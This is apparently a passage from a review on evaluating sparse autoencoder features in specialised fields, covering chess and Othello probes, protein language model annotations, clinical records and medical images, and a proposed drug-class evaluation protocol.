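How the discs are labelled matters too. Linear probes fail on these models when discs are labelled "white" and "black", but succeed when they are labelled "mine" and "yours", where "mine" refers to the player whose turn it is. Even someone who knew the game perfectly would have concluded that the model had no simple representation of the board if they had labelled the discs by colour.

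### Why the results don't carry over to language

Karvonen and colleagues say that their scores apply only to chess and Othello, that they chose the properties themselves, and that building equally objective scores for language is a significant challenge. The rules of chess determine every label, but no program can determine conclusively from a hospital discharge letter whether the patient has heart failure.

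The games also don't test rare concepts, which are the hardest part of specialised evaluation. A board has 64 squares, and most of the basic properties are true in a fair number of games. An SAE design could do very well on these properties and still miss a disease that appears once in a million tokens.

Protein labels are closer to medical labels than chess labels are, because they come from experts, cover thousands of concepts that vary widely in frequency, and have gaps. But like chess labels, they are tied to exact positions, and most medical texts lack labels this precise.

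### Residues and Swiss-Prot

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters and call each position a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Residues that are far apart in the string can be neighbours in the folded protein.

A protein language model treats each residue as a token. ESM-2, the model used in most of these studies, learns by predicting hidden residues from the rest of the chain, without any labels for what the proteins do.

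Swiss-Prot is the part of the UniProt protein database that human curators have reviewed. An entry might record that residues 40 to 290 form a kinase domain (a unit that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules), that residue 166 is part of the active site where the reaction happens, and that two other residues bind a metal ion. An SAE test can use each kind of annotation as a concept.

### Precision by residue, recall by region

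In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs with 10,240 latents on each of the six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model. They compared the latents with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts on 50,000 proteins. Ordinary F1 worked badly because annotations often cover much more of the protein chain than latents do. For example, one latent fires on two particular residues in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of residues long. It was never wrong on the 45 domains in the test set, but its recall was 0.011 because it stayed off on nearly all their other residues.

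Simon and Zou therefore count precision by residue and recall by region:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{residues where the latent fires correctly}}{\text{all residues where it fires}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{annotated regions where it fires at least once}}{\text{all annotated regions}}$$

F1 combines the two in the usual way. The recombinase latent now has a recall of 1.0.

For example, a concept might have four annotated regions of 100 residues each, and a latent might fire on two residues in each of three regions and on two residues elsewhere.

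| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/400 = 0.015 | 0.03 |
| InterPLM score | 6/8 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.75 |

The asymmetry makes sense because firing outside a region is an error, while firing on only part of a region may mean the latent represents something more specific than the label. The score can still detect absorption. If a latent for kinases stays off on one family of kinases, it misses those regions completely and its recall falls.

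But the score makes high recall very easy to reach on long regions. Suppose a latent fires at random on 1% of residues. It has a 95% chance of hitting a 300-residue region at least once, but only a 5% chance of hitting a five-residue region. If the 300-residue regions make up 30% of all residues, the random latent has a precision of 0.30, a recall of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.46, close to the 0.5 above which Simon and Zou count an association. Scores for broad concepts therefore mean little until they are compared with chance.

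A medical version would have the same trade-off. A latent that fires only on the word "warfarin" in a long paragraph about blood clotting should probably get credit for detecting the paragraph's topic, but one that fires on every third comma should not.

### What counts as a match

Simon and Zou matched latents to concepts on half of the proteins and checked the matches on the other half. In the best layer, 2,548 latents had an F1 above 0.5 with some concept on both halves. No layer had more than 46 neurons that met this threshold. The latents matched up to 143 concepts, and the neurons matched up to 15. When the model's weights were shuffled, the SAEs matched no concepts except single amino acids.

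If the two SAE figures come from the same layer, each matched concept has about 18 latents on average. Some of these divide a concept usefully, such as three latents that fire on different parts of the region around a kinase's active site. Others match a label that doesn't describe them well. Three latents matched TonB-dependent receptors, a type of barrel-shaped protein in bacterial membranes, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611, but only the first is specific to these receptors. The other two fire on barrel-shaped proteins more generally. Similarly, a latent for heart problems might pass a test for atrial fibrillation if most of the heart patients in the test had it.

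A close match to a label also doesn't show what a latent does in the model. Simon and Zou tested three latents that fire on every third residue in collagen-like stretches, where the amino acid glycine recurs at that interval. Raising these latents at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Latents that matched the label "glycine" almost perfectly, with F1 scores up to 0.995, affected only the position where the researchers changed them. A test with amino acid labels would favour these glycine latents and would not measure whether a latent tracks the repeating pattern.

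### Shifted labels

A researcher can find the score expected by chance by breaking the link between labels and activations and running the test again. Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1* by sliding the labels along each protein. They trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on the activations of Boltz-1, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure.

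In a protein of 12 residues with an annotated region at positions 3 to 5, a shift of six moves the label to positions 9 to 11. Labels that run off the end reappear at the beginning. The protein keeps the same number of regions with almost the same lengths, but they no longer mark anything real. A latent that fires only at position 4 loses its match, while a latent that fires everywhere scores as well as before. Jedryszek and colleagues then subtract:

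$$\text{signal} = F_1(\text{real labels}) - F_1(\text{shifted labels})$$

Scattering the labels at random would be simpler, but it would make the test too lenient. Real annotations come in runs, and so do many latents' activations. Runs that overlap tend to do so at several residues, so high scores occur by chance more often than with scattered labels. Random scattering would also split one region of 100 residues into many tiny ones, which would change what recall by region measures.

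### The luckiest of 2,048 latents

The shifted labels also help with a second problem. Finding the best latent for a concept means trying every latent in the dictionary, so the top score is partly due to luck.

Suppose the F1 scores of 2,048 useless latents on a rare concept average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.07. If the scores are roughly normal, the best will be about 3.4 standard deviations above the average, at 0.34. Scores for a common concept vary less because there are more examples. With the same average and a standard deviation of 0.01, the best would be only about 0.13. A larger dictionary makes the problem worse, as the best of 16,384 latents would score about 0.38 on the rare concept.

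This inflation, often called the winner's curse, is greatest for the rare concepts that specialists care about most. It appeared in the Boltz-1 study, where the best single latent sometimes beat a linear probe tested on proteins it hadn't trained on. Jedryszek and colleagues found that these were mostly rare concepts on which the probe scored near zero. Repeating the search with shifted labels produced nearly the same best scores, so almost no signal remained. Common concepts with good latents, such as the disulfide bonds that link parts of a protein, kept their advantage over chance.

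A null test with shifted labels needs to repeat the search for the best latent. If a researcher picks the latent using the real labels and then tests only that latent on the shifted ones, its real score will probably look good by comparison, because the latent was not chosen to match the shifted labels. Holding back some of the proteins for testing, as Simon and Zou did, removes this inflation more directly, but it leaves fewer examples of rare concepts for choosing the latent.

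For concepts with plenty of labels, the probe still clearly outperformed the best single latents. On helices and strands, the two regular shapes that stretches of a protein chain take, the probe scored 0.85 and 0.82 at the last layer of Boltz-1's main network. The best single latents scored 0.73 and 0.51, even though the researchers chose and scored them on the same proteins. A probe on all the latents together scored about 97% as high as the ordinary probe, so the SAE had again spread the information across latents instead of losing it.

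### A blank is not a "no"

Swiss-Prot records what somebody has established about a protein. If an entry doesn't mention a helix at some position, the protein may have no helix there, or nobody may have recorded it. The InterPLM score treats both cases as no helix, so a latent that correctly fires on an unrecorded helix gets a lower precision score.

Jedryszek and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing two sets of labels for the same activations, one from Swiss-Prot and one from DSSP. DSSP is a program that uses a protein's three-dimensional structure to label every residue as helix, strand or neither.

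| | Probe's F1 on Swiss-Prot labels | Probe's F1 on DSSP labels | Swiss-Prot "false positives" that DSSP confirms | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | 0.41 | 0.85 | 90% | 36% |
| Strand | 0.33 | 0.83 | 61% | 10% |

Most of the apparent errors on helices were therefore missing labels. If a probe marks 100 residues as helix and 30 of them are labelled as helix in Swiss-Prot, its measured precision is 0.30. If 63 of the other 70 are helices too, its true precision is 0.93.

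The DSSP labels also have a weakness, because they come from structures predicted by another program, AlphaFold, rather than determined by experiment. Using Boltz-1's own predicted structures instead changed the helix score by only 0.06 to 0.08, so disagreement between the two programs can't explain the gap.

Jedryszek and colleagues conclude that scores on sparse annotations are lower bounds. This is right for precision, unless someone has inflated the score by selecting a latent that scored well by chance, but it is less certain for recall. Curators have annotated well-studied protein families most thoroughly, so the recorded recall would be too high if a latent found all the regions in those families but missed the same kind of region in obscure ones.

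Missing labels can also distort a ranking. If curators have recorded 90% of zinc-binding sites but only 20% of another kind, two equally good latents, one for each kind, will get very different scores. The same would happen with hospital diagnosis codes, which staff record partly for billing and may leave out when a condition is minor.

### False positives as discoveries

Sometimes an apparent false positive reveals a missing annotation. In Simon and Zou's dictionary, one latent fires on a single residue in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins on which it fired strongly had the annotation, and InterPro, which combines several sources of protein annotation, lists a Nudix motif for the exception. Another latent fired on proteins whose peptidase S1 domain was missing from Swiss-Prot but recorded in other databases.

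Such cases are useful, but they also make it easy for researchers to excuse a bad latent by saying that its errors are undiscovered biology. The Nudix case is convincing because a second database confirmed it. Simon and Zou also use a latent to suggest binding sites in bacterial enzymes that transfer sugars, but they say these suggestions need further validation.

Laboratory measurements can check latents without more annotation. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* matched latents to annotated functions, then examined how mutations changed them. The more positions at which a mutation weakened one of these latents, the more function the protein lost in laboratory assays of large numbers of mutations. The study didn't train on the assay results, so they are fairly independent evidence that the latents track something biologically important.

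### More labelled latents, fewer covered concepts

In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) give some of the most detailed figures on how much of a protein dictionary expert labels explain. They trained RumiFold, a chat model, to predict protein structures and then to answer questions about proteins. It receives each protein as activations from ESM-C, a newer protein language model. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on these activations and on RumiFold's internal record of the folded protein. They did this before and after training RumiFold to predict functions from the Gene Ontology, a standard hierarchy of what genes and proteins do.

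They compared the latents with 562 concepts that apply to residues and 8,714 that apply to whole proteins. A latent gets a label only if it predicts the concept on held-out proteins better than an equally large untrained dictionary does.

| SAE trained on | Latents with a label | Domains, repeats and motifs covered (of 179) | Binding sites covered (of 141) | Active sites covered (of 69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
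| ESM-C input | 21.3% | 37 | 17 | 7 |
| RumiFold, before function training | 13.6% | 50 | 32 | 13 |
| RumiFold, after function training | 13.7% | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| Nothing (untrained dictionary) | 1.1% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The ESM-C dictionary has by far the largest share of labelled latents, yet it covers the fewest concepts in all three groups. Lu and colleagues found that most of its labelled latents detect a protein family. Fifty latents that each detect a different family raise the labelled share but don't help someone looking for active sites. After function training, RumiFold's dictionary has nearly three times as many active-site concepts with their own latent. For a specialist with a list of concepts, the number covered is a better measure than the share of latents with labels.

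Even so, 50 of the 69 active-site concepts have no latent of their own. Some of these gaps may come from the labels, because Lu and colleagues also count a missing annotation as a "no". Others seem to come from the SAE. In two versions of a separate test, probes on ESM-C's raw activations identified active-site residues fairly well, with average precision of about 0.71 and 0.86. Much of the information was therefore available to a dictionary that covered only 7 concepts. In a third version, which tested across protein families, average precision was only 0.15, so the probes may have relied on recognising families rather than active sites.

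The measured advantage over ESM-C may also be too large. Lu and colleagues trained the ESM-C dictionary on ESM-C's final layer, which RumiFold takes as input. That layer did worst of those they tested at placing proteins with similar functions close together. An earlier layer might have produced more latents for active sites without any training on structure.

Other fields of biology have far fewer labels. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a standard database of short functional motifs held only about 350 in 2025, because finding each one takes slow laboratory work. An SAE that learned thousands of real motifs could match at most about 350 of them to entries in the database.

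### Labels from shape

Computing labels from a protein's structure is one way around missing annotations. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) trained SAEs of the same size as InterPLM's on the same ESM-2 model. For each residue, they used 44 numbers to describe the shape of the chain within ten positions on either side, such as how sharply it bends and twists and how many other residues are nearby. They then trained a classifier for each latent to predict from these numbers where the latent fires.

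At layer 4, shape predicted the activity of 93% of latents better than chance, compared with 61% for InterPro annotations of the same residues. But a classifier can beat chance here while explaining little of a latent's activity. A typical latent fires on about 1% of residues, so guessing gives an average precision of about 0.01, and a classifier that reached only 0.05 could count as better than chance. Even simple facts about where a residue lies in the chain predicted the activity of 79% of latents better than chance.

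Most of the predictions were weak, however. Of the latents that passed at layer 4, 82% had an average precision below 0.3 and only 6% were above 0.6. Shape therefore explains roughly one latent in 18 well at that layer, and fewer at the other two layers reported.

The significance test may also be too lenient. Setlur and colleagues shuffled each latent's active residues within a protein, which scatters activations that normally come in runs. Sliding the runs intact along the chain would have been a stricter comparison. Retraining the classifiers on shuffled data for one layer removed only about 0.3% of the significant latents, but it used the same kind of shuffling.

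Shape can distinguish latents that share an annotation. Four latents at layer 4 had the same InterPro label, for a domain found in certain enzymes. On one protein, the first fired at the two ends of a group of helices, the second in the middle of the group, the third on the connecting stretches, and the fourth on the next set of helices. The classifiers for all four latents scored above 0.65. A dictionary that looks redundant by its database labels may therefore contain distinctions that biologists would readily recognise from the structure.

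Shape can also predict when latents fire in proteins that have no annotations. Setlur and colleagues applied their classifiers to 50,000 families of proteins known only from DNA in environmental samples. In 16% of the families, shape predicted the firing of at least one layer 6 latent well (average precision above 0.5). In the other 84%, it predicted none that well.

Most of the structures came from AlphaFold, which was trained on many of the same proteins as ESM-2. If the two models share an error, the latents could match a shape that doesn't exist. Setlur and colleagues acknowledged this circularity and checked a small subset against structures determined by experiment. A classifier with 44 inputs is also not yet an explanation, because someone still has to look at the shape and identify it.

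### Matching a label without controlling the model

A latent or probe can match dense, accurate labels and still have little influence on the model. Jedryszek and colleagues tested this by adding probe directions to Boltz-1's activations and measuring how the predicted structure changed. The helix direction raised the share of residues in helices by 3.9 percentage points, and the coil direction raised the share in coil (the irregular stretches between helices and strands) by 6.1 points.

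The direction for strands had no such effect. On the same proteins, it identified strand residues with an F1 of 0.78 and a precision of 0.93, but adding it never raised the share of strands by more than 0.3 points at any of 13 layers. Jedryszek and colleagues suspect that the model builds strands from a separate set of activations for pairs of residues, because strands form by lining up next to each other. A label test on single residues can't detect this, however good its labels are.

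### Descriptions written by a language model

Swiss-Prot concepts match fewer than 20% of InterPLM's latents across layers. Simon and Zou used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe the rest. They sampled 1,200 latents and, for each one, gave Claude information about 40 proteins, with the strength and position of the activations. Claude then used its description to predict how strongly the latent would fire on other proteins. The typical correlation between the predicted and real values was 0.72.

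How well a latent matched Swiss-Prot annotations barely correlated with how well Claude could describe it (0.11), so a latent that matches no label well may still have a clear meaning. For example, Claude described a latent that fires on a spiral of short strands, which occurs in proteins with different functions and has no Swiss-Prot annotation.

This test is less demanding than the one with labels. Claude predicted only the highest activation in each protein, so a description could score well by naming the right family even if it was wrong about which residues matter, just as a description can pass detection and fail fuzzing. Claude also received the new proteins' database entries, including the curators' written notes, so it could find patterns that no standard label covers but would struggle with proteins nobody has written about. The test excluded latents that fired strongly on too few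 proteins, which probably removed many of the most specialised ones.

Suppose an SAE has a latent for a loop that binds a molecule no biologist has studied. A search of Swiss-Prot would leave the latent unlabelled or give it the name of the larger domain around the loop. The geometric method might show that the loop has the same unusual shape in many proteins, but it couldn't identify what binds there. A language model might name the protein families in which the loop occurs. Mutation experiments could show that the proteins stop working when the loop changes. A biologist would still have to identify the molecule. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a study of small antibodies, likewise found that working out the physical meaning of individual latents still relies heavily on manual inspection by experts.

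## How are features evaluated in medicine?

Medicine has some of the most detailed ontologies of any field, but few texts in which experts have labelled individual words. Even so, several studies have gone beyond the reconstruction and automated interpretability scores that O'Neill and colleagues reported for their medical SAEs, and have checked latents against diagnoses, later illness, search results and doctors' judgement.

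### Diagnosis codes

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is the standard list of codes for diagnoses. After a hospital stay, a trained coder reads the documentation and assigns codes for what the patient had. The codes form a hierarchy. In ICD-9-CM, an older American version, atrial fibrillation (427.31) falls under heart rhythm disorders (427), which are in the chapter on circulatory diseases (390–459).

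Researchers can get expert labels from coded records at no extra cost, but the records have gaps, as Swiss-Prot does, and staff may copy a code from an earlier stay. A code also applies to the whole stay, so it can't be used for a token-level test.

### Category purity

Some medical models read coded events instead of text. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) studied FlatASCEND, a small model of this kind. Each of its tokens is one event, such as a high result on a particular blood test or a prescription for a sedative, and each event belongs to a broad category such as laboratory results, medication or diagnoses. They trained SAEs with 3,072 latents and counted the events on which each latent fires. The results below are for outpatient records.

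| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that fire on a single event type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of event types per latent | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Latents that fire within a single category | 85.3% | 4.4% |

The latents at layer 0 are very pure, but many only repeat information already in the record. At layer 6, 92.2% of latents draw more than half of their activation from one category. Sainsbury and colleagues warn that this is a weaker property than representing a single concept, because the categories are coarse. For example, a latent that fires on sodium, cholesterol and white blood cells has perfect category purity, since all three are laboratory results.

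The 92.2% also has no chance level to compare it with. If laboratory results made up 60% of all events, a latent that fired at random would get about 60% of its activation from them and pass. A latent that fired equally on a diagnosis of sepsis, a high white cell count and antibiotics would fail, even though a doctor would recognise that all three relate to the same illness.

A purity score for medical images has a similar weakness. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used 909,873 slices from CT and MRI scans, with labels for the organs visible in each. They take the ten images on which a latent fires most strongly and compute

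$$M = C\left(1 - \frac{H}{\log 121}\right)$$

where C is the average overlap between the images' lists of organs, H is the entropy of the organ counts (higher when more organs appear), and 121 is the number of organ labels. If all ten images show only the brain, M is 1. If all ten show the same 20 organs, M is 0.38, even though the images agree just as well. The score therefore favours parts of the body with few labelled organs. A latent for brain scans from one brand of scanner would score 1.

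With the best settings, SAEs on DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, scored 0.71, averaged over the ten highest-scoring latents. The highest score for a network with random weights was 0.20, so the measure does detect learning. SAEs on BiomedParse, a biomedical model, scored between 0.04 and 0.39, so some scored no better than those on the random network.

### Agreement with ICD chapters

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, used an ontology directly. They labelled each of 8,617 hospital discharge summaries with one of 17 ICD-9 chapters, based only on the stay's primary code. They chose chapters because they doubted that latents would distinguish individual codes. They then searched the SAEs of 11 Qwen and Gemma models for the latent that best separates each chapter's summaries from the rest.

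At the best layer, single latents reached an AUC of 0.80–0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70–0.90 in the Gemma models. An ordinary linear probe reached 0.90–0.93 in ten of the 11. Nearly all the SAEs were general-purpose, so such SAEs seem to have latents for broad areas of medicine. This doesn't show that they have latents for particular diseases, because a single chapter covers many of them. The circulatory chapter, for example, includes atrial fibrillation, strokes and varicose veins.

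A latent could also do well without responding to disease. Surgeons and psychiatrists write differently, so a latent that fires on the usual headings in one department's summaries would separate that department's patients from others. The summaries also include a section that names the discharge diagnosis. To see what the latents respond to, Vaidyanathan and colleagues took the ten best latents for each chapter and counted how many fired on other texts. In the Qwen models, an average of 2.0–2.7 of the ten fired on the bare name of a diagnosis, 0.3–0.6 on summaries from the neighbouring chapter, and almost none on sentences about sport or geography.

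They conclude that the latents respond to the clinical situation rather than to vocabulary. The result for neighbouring chapters is good evidence that the latents are specific, because those summaries are also full-length. The low count for bare diagnoses is less informative, because a bare diagnosis gives a latent only a few tokens on which to fire. Neither check rules out that the latents respond to departmental style, since neighbouring chapters often belong to different departments.

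The code ranges in an appendix are wrong from the seventh chapter on. Codes 390–459 appear under the sense organs instead of circulatory diseases, and every later range is shifted too. If the researchers had assigned labels by these ranges, a heart attack (code 410) would count as a disease of the sense organs. They probably didn't, because that chapter has only 89 summaries and heart disease is a very common reason for admission. But the printed counts also add up to 9,217 instead of 8,617, so the labels need checking before anyone uses them.

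The other problem is that the study averages a model's activations over the whole summary and passes this average through the SAE. Researchers normally train SAEs on the activations of single tokens, and different latents may fire on the average than on the tokens, so a latent that identifies heart patients from the average may not fire on the words about their hearts.

### Causal effect

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information. They built a direction for each chapter from the SAE:

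$$v = W_{dec}\,(\bar{f}_{in} - \bar{f}_{out})$$

Here the two averages are of latent activations on summaries inside and outside the chapter. Each model had to choose the right chapter from a list of 17, with the direction for the correct chapter added to the activations at the last token. This raised the probability of the right answer by 0.041–0.078 in the five Qwen models but by only 0.001–0.019 in the six Gemma models, and for two of the Gemma models the 95% interval included zero. Subtracting the effect of random directions left no increase in two of the Gemma models.

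This is evidence about a direction in the model more than about any latent. The decoder is linear, so v is the difference between the average reconstructions of the two groups. With a perfect SAE, v would equal the difference between their average activations, which can be computed without an SAE. The SAE-derived v shifted the answers more than the difference in average activations did, but the experiment doesn't show which latents were responsible.

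The choice of layer mattered far more for changing the answer than for detecting the chapter. In one Qwen model, steering changed the answer's probability by 0.283 at the most responsive layer and by 0.022 at other layers where the chapter was about equally easy to detect. A latent's AUC is therefore a poor guide to its influence on the answer.

When three of the models wrote their own diagnoses, steering towards the correct chapter produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct answers per hundred patients. Random directions didn't help, and directions for the wrong chapter made the answers worse. However, the researchers used the right answer to choose each direction. A direction that only made the model mention the heart more often would also help with heart patients and harm the others, even though it wouldn't help the model tell them apart.

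Sainsbury and colleagues ran a more specific test with the blood thinner warfarin, which raises INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. They weakened or removed latents that fire on high INR results and measured how much less the model's simulated patients responded to warfarin. As in the first-letter experiments, they made sure the SAE's reconstruction error didn't affect the result. In the strongest version, the response fell by 0.140, compared with an average of 0.055 for random sets of latents. But at least one random set reduced the response by about as much, so the result wasn't significant. In the team's earlier work, the whole warfarin effect was only 0.052, so removing random latents may have been enough to cancel it.

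### Predicting what happens to patients

Testing a latent against outcomes such as death can make it look better than it is, although outcomes seem more objective than codes. For example, the record may contain an order for comfort care near the end of a fatal hospital stay. A latent that activates on that order predicts death very well, but only because the doctors have already concluded that the patient is dying.

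Sainsbury and colleagues measured this effect by predicting death from the full record and then from an early part of it. The figures are AUCs for classifiers trained on the SAE's latents, on the model's own activations, and on simple counts of events.

| Patients and period | SAE latents | Model's activations | Event counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care (MIMIC-IV), full record | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
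| Intensive care (MIMIC-IV), first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| Intensive care (eICU), full record | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| Intensive care (eICU), first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| Outpatients, first year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

The SAE looks better than the model it came from when both use the full record, but this advantage disappears when they use only the early part, and in two of the three datasets the SAE then does worse than counting events. The outpatient comparison is less certain than the others because it includes only 41 deaths.

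The best individual predictor of death in MIMIC-IV was a latent for high troponin, a sign of heart damage, which also fired on high white cell counts. This link makes clinical sense, but only 21% of latents at this layer had a close match in every pair of training runs, so another run might not produce it. The team therefore advises readers to treat individual latents as illustrations.

Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, tested latents one at a time on a much larger set of outcomes. They trained SAEs on embeddings (single vectors that summarise a whole input) of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. They then compared 4,285 latents with 141 conditions that doctors first recorded one to four years after the scan. Of the 604,185 pairs, 4,463 showed a positive association after a strict correction for multiple testing, and these pairs involved 397 latents.

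About 69% of these associations reappeared in other patients at the same hospital, and 74% at a second hospital. At a third site, which lacked enough laboratory data, 55% of the associations for scans and reports reappeared. This is much stronger evidence than a single score on the original patients, but replication can't show that a latent tracks a disease. A latent for a surgical drain would probably predict infection in every hospital, because patients with drains are very sick.

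Holland and colleagues adjusted each association for age, sex, race, weight, smoking, alcohol use and up to ten other latents. Only 26.8% of the associations remained. A latent for fluid in the abdomen, which can accompany many serious illnesses, lost 54 of its 68 associations. The adjustment is only approximate because it depends on a cut-off that the team chose by inspection. A latent can also still be a proxy for something nobody measured, and some of the "future" diseases may have been present at the time of the scan but not yet coded.

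By this measure, the best latent in the dictionary is I87, which comes from the CT scans. It predicts 96 of the 141 conditions, and 52 of these associations remained after adjustment. Yet its meaning is unclear. Covering parts of the images showed that it depends mainly on the liver, spleen, duodenum and nearby veins. It often fires in patients without a gallbladder, but that doesn't explain its predictions. It could represent a sign of disease that radiologists have overlooked, or a mixture of several familiar signs.

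### Retrieval

Doctors often want to find similar cases, so a useful set of latents should help them search. Wesp and colleagues described each scan by its five most active latents and looked for the scans with the most similar descriptions. To score the results, they compared the full embeddings of the original and retrieved images. For BiomedParse, the average similarity was 0.954. Searching with the full embeddings gave 0.976, so five latents kept 97.7% of that similarity.

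That percentage is less impressive than it looks, because one latent alone scored 0.93, or about 95%. Images chosen at random may also score highly, but the study gives no figure for them. If their similarity were 0.90, the five latents would improve on it by 0.054 out of a possible 0.076, or 71%. The study also didn't run this test on the network with random weights, so it isn't clear how much of the score depends on what the model has learned.

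The test measures similarity only by the model's own embedding, not by clinical criteria, so latents for the type of scan and the height of the slice could score very well. Such latents might retrieve a healthy liver for a patient with liver cancer, and the test couldn't detect this mistake because its dataset excludes diseased patients. In a demonstration with one written query, for abdominal CT scans of an elderly patient, BiomedParse's latents retrieved chest images, while DINOv3's retrieved abdominal scans despite its lower retrieval score of 92.8%.

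Text retrieval can use a better standard, because some datasets include judgements of which passages answer a question. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained SAEs on embeddings of medical questions and passages, and scored the top ten results by relevance and order. The scores below are for one general-purpose embedding model. Only CURE provided training data for the SAEs.

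| Dataset | Original embedding | SAE, 64 active latents | Same training without sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE (clinical questions) | 53.1 | 57.1 | 61.9 |
| MIRIAD (medical literature) | 77.2 | 68.8 | 75.1 |
| NFCorpus (nutrition) | 38.2 | 31.9 | 36.6 |

The SAE beat the original embedding on CURE, but not because of its sparsity. The training also rewarded the SAE for bringing questions closer to their relevant passages, and without this reward a non-sparse version did no better than the original. A retrieval score measures all the active latents together, so a good score doesn't show that any one of them has a clear meaning.

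Single searches can be more informative. One search was for the laboratory tests newborns need while taking retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. The SAE ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer twenty-third. Latents labelled "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" favoured the wrong passage because it repeats those words. Only the latent for infant health favoured the right one. The three misleading latents may all have accurate labels, and they would help with many other searches.

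### Clinicians' judgement

None of these studies reports a blind rating of latents by clinicians. In the closest study, by Bouchacourt and Brison, five medical experts each read a passage and a description of a latent, then predicted on a four-point scale whether the latent would fire. Their average prediction was right for 27 of 30 passages and correlated with the correct answers at 0.81. The task resembles automated detection, with experts in place of the language model, but the paper doesn't describe it as blind.

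The 30 latents came from the 60 with the highest automated interpretability scores in a dictionary of 3,072, so the result does not apply to typical latents. With only one passage per latent, the 95% interval for the accuracy is wide, about 73–98%. The experts made no false positive errors, perhaps because the passages on which a latent did not fire were mostly about other topics. A latent that fires on the word "pneumonia" would pass such a test with the description "pneumonia", even if it also fired on "no sign of pneumonia". Doctors could detect this fault only if the test included passages in which the disease is ruled out.

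Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran a blind comparison of a model's answers. An orthopaedic surgeon in training and a medical student made 228 choices between pairs of answers to questions about bones, joints and muscles. They preferred the answer with the stronger activation along the musculoskeletal direction 56% of the time, which is close to chance, and 76% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the largest difference in activation. The raters may simply have liked answers that stayed on the subject. In some pairs, the researchers had told the model to answer as the wrong kind of specialist. In the comparison without such answers, the raters chose the answer with the stronger activation 48% of the time.

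Expert inspection can find meanings that automated checks miss. Holland and colleagues had a language model describe their latents and test the descriptions on new patients, using radiology reports instead of the images. By this test, 88.6% of the latents from reports were interpretable, but only 52.5% of those from images. One latent that failed the test, I76, predicted sepsis. When radiologists looked at the scans, they saw bowels badly swollen with fluid, which the reports hadn't consistently mentioned.

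But the radiologists looked at I76 because it predicted sepsis and other serious conditions, and the study describes no blinding. People who know that a group of scans belongs together and that the patients later became ill may find a pattern in almost any group. In a blind test, radiologists who don't know what I76 predicts would see these scans mixed with others on which it is inactive, and try to separate them using only the description.

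## How can a domain-aware evaluation be designed?

Studies of proteins, board games and hospital records have each dealt with part of the problem of testing latents in a specialised field, and their methods can be combined into one protocol. Drug classes are a convenient example because their hierarchy is short. "Atenolol" implies "beta-blocker", which implies "drug". Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure. All the numbers in the drug example are invented.

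### Starting from a decision

Suppose a hospital's language model summarises patients' notes for the emergency department. A patient who is bleeding internally usually has a fast pulse, but a beta-blocker can hide this sign. The hospital's researchers want to monitor a latent that fires whenever the notes mention a beta-blocker, and they have two public SAEs to choose from.

A team comparing two SAEs needs to decide which is better and whether either is good enough. Ranking them settles only the first question. The second requires a pass mark, which the team should set before seeing any scores. For example, it might require a beta-blocker latent to fire on at least 90% of the mentions of each common beta-blocker. A researcher who only wants to browse a dictionary for ideas could accept far more misses but would want few false alarms.

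The decision may also make the SAE unnecessary. An ordinary linear probe will probably detect beta-blockers better than any latent, so the hospital needs another reason to use an SAE, such as finding other concepts the model has learned that nobody thought to label.

### Concepts at several depths and frequencies

An ontology gives researchers a list of concepts that they didn't choose to suit their SAE. For drugs, they could use the World Health Organization's ATC classification, which groups medicines by the part of the body they act on, then by use and chemistry. They should sample concepts from several levels, because feature absorption affects general concepts and missing latents affect specific ones.

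Depth and frequency are hard to separate, since every mention of atenolol is also a mention of a beta-blocker. If the latents for single drugs do worse than those for classes, it could be because single drugs are more specific or because they are rarer. The sample should include a class that is about as rare in the notes as atenolol, perhaps antimalarials, and some drugs that are much rarer, such as nadolol. The researchers should count mentions in the SAE's training text as well as in the hospital's notes, because how often a concept appears in the training text affects whether the SAE learns it.

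Some concepts have more than one parent. Timolol is a beta-blocker that doctors also use as eye drops for glaucoma, and ATC lists it under both the heart and the eye. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) lets a concept have several parents instead of requiring the hierarchy to be a tree.

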